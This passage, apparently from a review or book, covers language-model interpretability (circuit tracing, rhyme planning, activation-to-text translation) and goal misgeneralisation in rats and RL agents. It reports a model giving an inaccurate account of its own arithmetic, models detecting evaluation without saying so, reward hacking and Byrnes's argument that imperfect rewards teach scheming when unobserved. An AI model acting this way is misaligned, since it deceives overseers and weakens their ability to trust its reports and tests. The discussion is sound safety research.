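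The network's use of the board may still be narrow. Using their inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues found that when networks trained on Othello learn a new task, they tend to confuse positions that have the same legal moves. Othello is also unusually convenient to study because we know what a complete description of a position contains, which nobody knows for a conversation.

### How a language model adds

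Circuit tracing needs no such list in advance, although people still have to interpret the results. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

One obstacle is that single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Two units can hold three concepts, for example, if each concept is a direction and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

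(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither unit then stands for a single concept, and activating the first concept also registers as −0.5 on each of the other two. This does little harm if the three concepts rarely occur together.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for part of the model. The replacement has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones and to the answer. They discarded the weak connections, grouped similar features by hand, and drew the result as a diagram. Because the diagram describes the replacement, they checked whether it also applied to the original model by changing the corresponding activity there.

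When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The diagram shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not explain.

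The model adds 36 and 59 by a less familiar method. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another set works like a memorised table and supplies the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95. This is a procedure in Marr's sense, and it differs from both carrying tens and counting on in ones.

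The feature for 6 plus 9 is active in text that hardly looks like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted a year ending in 8.

When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying. Newell and Simon relied on what people said while solving a problem, and could check it only against those people's other behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues could compare the model's explanation with the activity that produced the answer, and the explanation was wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and learned to add in some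 other way. Their result concerns an explanation given afterwards, so it tells us little about people who think aloud as they work.

### How language models plan a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude represents possible rhymes before it writes a line of verse. They had expected it to improvise until the last word and then pick one that rhymed. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases.

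The study found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, and outsiders cannot repeat it because Claude's weights are private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 models that anyone can download, with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Their method is simple enough to set out in full. They collected lines ending in each of ten rhymes, recorded the model's activity at the end of every line, and averaged it for each rhyme. To change the planned rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they added this to the activity at one token:

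1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

Suppose that two of the thousands of numbers average 2 and 5 before an "-ing" rhyme, and 4 and 4 before an "-ight" rhyme. The differences are 2 and −1. The researchers multiply these by 1.5, so they add 3 to the first number and subtract 1.5 from the second.

After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally ended the second line with "sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the models, the change produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without it.

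Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left, with no indication that it came from a poem. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The same method worked on ordinary questions. When the researchers pushed the models from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart", all 23 also became less likely to write "an" and more likely to write "a" just before the answer.

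In one of them, Gemma 2 9B, much of the effect passed through two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Changing only these two heads reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the effect in four couplets. The heads contributed little when the model answered questions, so the model seems to use different components to plan a rhyme and to plan an answer.

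Training on next-word prediction has produced networks that represent a word several places ahead and produce intervening words that fit it, even though this training would seem the method most likely to yield the simple chain of words that Lashley rejected as an account of speech. The plan may be only a rhyme or a noun, and these experiments don't establish that the models can plan a whole argument.

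### Active features and a familiar chip

Features with the same label can do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect, because that feature helps the model produce the numerical codes for colours in web pages. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Someone who had only observed which features were active would probably have concluded that both contributed to the answer about grass.

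Even with interventions, the accounts are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes attention patterns from the original model as given, so it does not explain why attention heads attend to one earlier word and not another.

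An older experiment raises a more general doubt. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They could record and disable each of its 3,510 transistors, and engineers already knew how the chip worked. They treated running three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as the chip's behaviour.

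"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports disabling the transistors in a simulated chip one at a time and finding some whose loss stopped only one of three video games from starting. Each of these transistors does an elementary job that only one of the games happens to need at that point, but a neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might conclude that the cells were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the screen, though this was little help in working out their function. The analyses found much structure in the data, but they did not show how the chip processes information.

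Complete access to a system is therefore not enough to understand it. Disabling a transistor shows that something depends on it. Some interventions on language models are more informative because they test a prediction of a specific new output. For example, replacing Texas with California and getting "Sacramento" supports a claim about what the replaced part represents. But Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the chip's design, whereas language models have no such design, so a plausible diagram of one could be wrong in ways that nobody has thought to test.

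### From complete accounts to translations

Anthropic's researchers originally hoped to explain their models completely. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Explaining all of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

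Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to translate a language model's activity into text, using two copies of the model. One copy learns to describe a list of numbers taken from the model's activity, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information in the original activity.

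This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The descriptions still became more informative during training on all three models the researchers tested. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being evaluated but its written output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.

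A translation of this kind is useful but falls short of the earlier goal. It can show that the activity at some point concerns a rabbit or a test, but not the steps that led there. The translator is also a trained network whose workings nobody has explained. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change of priorities, including the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models, so the change does not show that a complete account is impossible. Researchers also disagree about how tangled the networks are. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that superposition can create strong connections between features that never occur together, so someone who reads the weights as if they were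 a computer program will find connections that have no useful function.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one language model have a single main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many apparently unrelated jobs turn out to be connected. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron does is only a start towards explaining the whole network. Jonas and Kording knew exactly what a transistor does, but the neuroscience methods they applied to a microprocessor didn't adequately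 explain how it processes information.

### Experiments from the outside

Some psychologists study language models only through their behaviour. In *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, Yax and Palminteri (2026) argue that psychology's behavioural methods suit language models because psychologists developed these methods for minds whose workings they could not observe directly. Language models are so large that how they work remains mostly opaque, and companies rarely disclose how they trained their models.

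Yax and Palminteri propose a Bayesian framework that applies to any system, whatever it is made of. The researcher starts with a probability for each hypothesis H and revises it after each answer:

P(H | answer) = P(answer | H) × P(H) / P(answer)

Suppose a model solves a well-known puzzle, and a researcher thinks it equally likely that the model can reason about such puzzles or has memorised this one. If a reasoner would succeed 90 per cent of the time and a memoriser 95 per cent, the model's success lowers the probability that it can reason from 50 to 49 per cent. The researcher then changes the puzzle's details, so that a reasoner would still succeed 90 per cent of the time but a memoriser only 20 per cent. If the model succeeds again, the probability that it can reason rises to about 81 per cent.

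A good experiment therefore has to separate the hypotheses, which requires knowing what the system receives as input. Yax and Palminteri use the biologists' term "umwelt" for the way a language model perceives and interacts with the world. For example, in Bowers's test of digit memory, a person has to remember the list after it has gone, but the list normally remains in the text a language model works from, so repeating 256 digits is more like copying than remembering. Researchers also have to allow for answers that vary between runs or with small changes of wording, and for test questions that were in the training data.

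On this approach, behaviour can make one explanation of a model's answers much more probable than another, unless both predict the same answers, as with the two food dispensers. Experimenters can often find a case where the predictions differ once they know what to look for. For example, the sum of 36 and 59 is 95. A person who adds in columns and forgets to carry gets 85, and has no obvious way to get 105. A model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could make either mistake, depending on whether the estimate was too low or too high. A psychologist could look for this pattern in thousands of sums, though the idea of looking for it came only from circuit tracing.

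### One artefact or thinking in general

Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, thinks work on language models is beginning to end a long period of bewilderment about the mind. Most scientists believed the mind is a physical mechanism, he argues, but they could say very little about how that mechanism produces open-ended conversation or flexible reasoning. Chomsky wrote that people understood the creative use of language no better than Descartes had. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone would ever explain general reasoning, because what a person thinks next may depend on anything else they know.

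Language models now converse and reason in this open-ended way, and Sripada points out that researchers can inspect, disturb, damage and retrain them. He accepts that building something is different from understanding it, and that explaining how language models use language would not by itself explain how people do. But it would describe at least one way a mechanism can use language. By tracing how Claude does sums and writes rhymes, researchers have produced small pieces of such a description, in more detail than psychologists usually have for human thought. So far these pieces cover simple tasks, and nobody has traced a whole open-ended conversation.

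The main objection is that such findings explain only one artefact. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by estimating the sum and looking up the last digit, but this gives no reason to think that people do the same. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes from recent research that language models tend to handle linguistic content differently from people, even when they perform well. He also finds that they are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks.

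Sripada thinks it more likely that people and language models have arrived at some of the same principles. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to test this by treating the models as a second class of intelligent system. If a feature of human cognition also appears in systems that developed under different pressures, it may reflect a general principle of how intelligence is organised. The study's example is modularity, the division of a mind into parts that specialise in different kinds of work. The study does not settle whether other features of human minds, such as early periods when some abilities are easiest to acquire, follow the same pattern.

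This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but the two kinds of system are not fully independent. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so some similarities may come from the text rather than from a general principle. The Othello network avoids this problem because it learned from random games, which contain no human habits. Its internal representation of the board is therefore better evidence that prediction alone can lead a system to represent the source of what it predicts, though only for a game played on 64 squares.

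## What behavioural training leaves unknown about a system's goals

A rat that turns right at a junction and finds food may have learned to turn right, or it may have learned where the food is. If it always starts from the same place, it behaves the same way in either case. AI safety researchers face the same problem with trained networks. Reward gets a system to do the right thing in training, but several different goals could produce that behaviour. Those goals may lead to very different behaviour outside training, so even someone who only wants a useful system has reason to care which one it learned.

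### A place or a turn

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a cross-shaped maze to try to distinguish the two possibilities. Their rats started from either of two opposite arms and found food in one of the other two. For one group the food stayed in the same arm, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the second group the experimenters moved the food so that a right turn always led to it. Hull's theory implied that the second task would be easier, while Tolman's implied that the first would be.

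Whyte (2009) reports in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* that every rat in the place group made ten runs in a row without a mistake, but only three of the eight rats in the turning group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can learn either task, but that heading for a place is simpler for them.

Other experimenters soon got the opposite result. In 1948 Blodgett and McCutchan always started their rats from the same arm and left the food in the same place, so the rats could reach it either by heading for that place or by repeating the same turn. The only landmark was a reflective disc. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, Frank Restle concluded in 1957 that rats use whatever cues they have and are not by nature either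 place learners or turn learners. A room full of landmarks favours learning a place.

Tolman's 1946 experiment also left open an explanation that the experimenters had missed. The rats in the place group always ran in the same direction from the junction, so they might have learned a direction. In 1949 Blodgett and colleagues moved the whole maze sideways to test whether rats learned a place, a turn or a direction, and the rats that could rely only on place made the most mistakes. Darlene Skinner and colleagues found in 2003 that rats learned a place as quickly as a turn if the experimenters rotated the maze instead, perhaps because the starting points then looked different. An experiment of this kind can only separate explanations that someone has thought of.

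What controls a rat's behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays the same. In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats to run from one arm of a maze to food in another. When they started the rats from the opposite arm on day 8, the rats went to where the food had been. On day 16 the rats made their usual turn instead, which took them away from that place. But if Packard and McGaugh temporarily switched off part of the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain, the rats again went to where the food had been. They still knew where the food was, although the habit of turning had come to control their behaviour.

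### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar ambiguity in networks trained by reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, one of the games the researchers used, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

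They call this goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in new conditions, but the pursuit of some goal still explains its actions better than a routine without a goal does. An agent that merely gets stuck does not meet this definition. Like Tolman's early use of "purpose", the definition refers only to behaviour, so it does not require the agent to represent its goal internally.

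The table shows the four main experiments.

| Rewarded in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Reaching cheese in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reaching a yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
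| Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

A success rate on its own can hide this failure. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, presumably because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was looking for the coin, since it may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

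The agent might also have been heading for the wall behind the coin, rather than just running to the right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the part that chooses moves. However, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The two parts had generalised differently, so the system may not have had a single goal.

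*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem more generally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same actions are optimal for both in every situation the agent meets there. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. For example, an agent trained only on correct labels may learn either to give correct labels or to give the labels a human engineer would give. This result does not show how often training goes wrong. It also leaves room for better tests, since agents with different goals will usually act differently in some situation.

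### Predicting preferences from training

Training history may be a better guide to a system's goals than the reward alone. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve were trained on a single target, such as a red cross, and the rest were trained on one target and then another. They then tested each agent's choices between every pair of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that appeared in no agent's training.

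They wanted to know whether an agent's choices fit together. Suppose each object has a score s, and the agent chooses A over B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Brown and Young fitted such scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in their training required this.

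Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. If the target was red in both stages, the second stage strengthened the preference for red and taught the agent relatively little about the new shape. This resembles Kamin's blocking. Brown and Young predicted an agent's choices from its training using a method partly inspired by models of associative learning like Rescorla's. Their method explains behaviour by its history, as Skinner wanted, but uses a few inner variables, as Hull did.

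The predictions were good even for kinds of training that Brown and Young had not used to fit the method. But their agents pursued only coloured shapes in small mazes, and other networks may not have the same preferences. These agents usually preferred matching shape to matching colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines preferred the matching colour.

Language models can misgeneralise too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in position A. The reward was correct every time, but the models learned to choose position A. Their written reasoning also became less consistent with the answers they selected. Later training without this bias reversed the shift unevenly.

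Similar outward behaviour can also teach a model different things, depending on the instructions that prompted it during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that deliberately eliciting a trait from a language model during training can suppress that trait afterwards.

### Byrnes on behaviourist reward

In all these cases except the maze with the yellow line, the reward was right but the learner drew the wrong lesson from it. Rewards can also be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that errors of this kind will eventually have much worse effects.

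Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Food in a Skinner box is an example, since the dispenser responds to the lever and not to what the rat expects. Nearly all rewards that AI researchers use are behaviourist. One exception is a reward for curiosity, which depends on how new something is to the agent. Byrnes thinks that human social and moral drives are also exceptions, because they respond to a person's thoughts. Someone may feel ashamed of a secret plan, for example.

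His argument has four steps:

1. A behaviourist reward penalises wrongdoing only when the people or programs that assign the reward detect it.
2. They cannot detect every case, especially borderline ones.
3. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently, but consistently rewards "follow the rules unless nobody will notice".
4. A capable learner will end up with the second motive, and will apply it to far more serious matters than those in its training.

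Byrnes concludes that such a system would scheme, meaning it would appear cooperative while looking for opportunities to do serious harm. He mainly has in mind future systems that plan and learn roughly as human brains do. He thinks the argument would also apply to language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning instead of next-token prediction. He admits that the basic argument is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning does not always find the strategy that earns the most reward.

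One objection is that punishing a system whenever it misbehaves would teach it to dislike misbehaving. Byrnes answers with the example of a prisoner who tries to escape several times and gets caught and punished. The prisoner learns that those attempts were bad ones, but he still wants to be free. The analogy is limited because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas training helps to form an AI system's motives. Whether punishment changes a motive or only teaches caution may depend on how early it comes.

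A learner might also prefer the simpler rule that leaves out the exception. Byrnes replies that game-playing systems already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He thinks simplicity determines which of two motives is learned only when the rewards don't favour either. This seems right, but it doesn't show how strongly a few undetected cases would favour the worse motive.

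Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that rewards usually cover a limited period, so training should encourage a long-term plan only if it pays off within that period. He thought Byrnes had shown at most that scheming might happen. Byrnes answered that people can pursue plans much longer than anything they have experienced, citing his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. Shah also pointed out that AI assistants that help supervise training need only be good enough that the learner cannot systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes replied that his claim concerned what the system would want, not whether it would get the chance to act on it.

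Another commenter asked whether the same argument applies to any imperfect reward, including one that depends on the agent's thoughts. Byrnes partly agreed, and acknowledged that he had not explained exactly how a better reward would avoid the problem. If every imperfect reward has this problem, the cause is errors in the reward, not specifically that it is behaviourist. Rewarding thoughts as well as actions might still reduce those errors.

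### Varied training and trust

The coin experiments also provide evidence that varied training narrows the possible goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. Suppose that an agent always completes its level and that running to the right finds a randomly placed coin 55.5 per cent of the time. Its average reward is then

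0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.555 × 10 ≈ 9.91

An agent that looks for the coin earns 10. The difference is under 1 per cent, but it seems that training can use it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level also went to coins elsewhere.

It is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. In the cheese maze, agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Variety also helps only if the reward is right in situations where the goals lead to different behaviour. A level with a moved coin favours the agent that looks for coins. In Byrnes's argument, the motives lead to different behaviour when violations go undetected, and the reward then favours the wrong motive. Adding more of these cases would make the problem worse unless the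 people assigning the reward also became better at judging them.

People trust guide dogs and airline pilots without examining their brains. They rely on training, tests in varied conditions and a record of good behaviour, and this usually works. It would be unreasonable to reject all such evidence about AI systems just because it falls short of proof.

People interpret a dog's behaviour using long experience of dogs, and a pilot's using what they know about human motives. Without this background, good behaviour is weaker evidence of a system's goals. The Brelands' pigs, for example, did their task eagerly until instinctive drift set in. Nobody has comparable experience of a new kind of network. Developers can, however, test identical copies of it in far more situations than any pilot will face, and interpretability offers another source of evidence. But current language models often identify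 a situation as a likely test, which makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of what they will do elsewhere.
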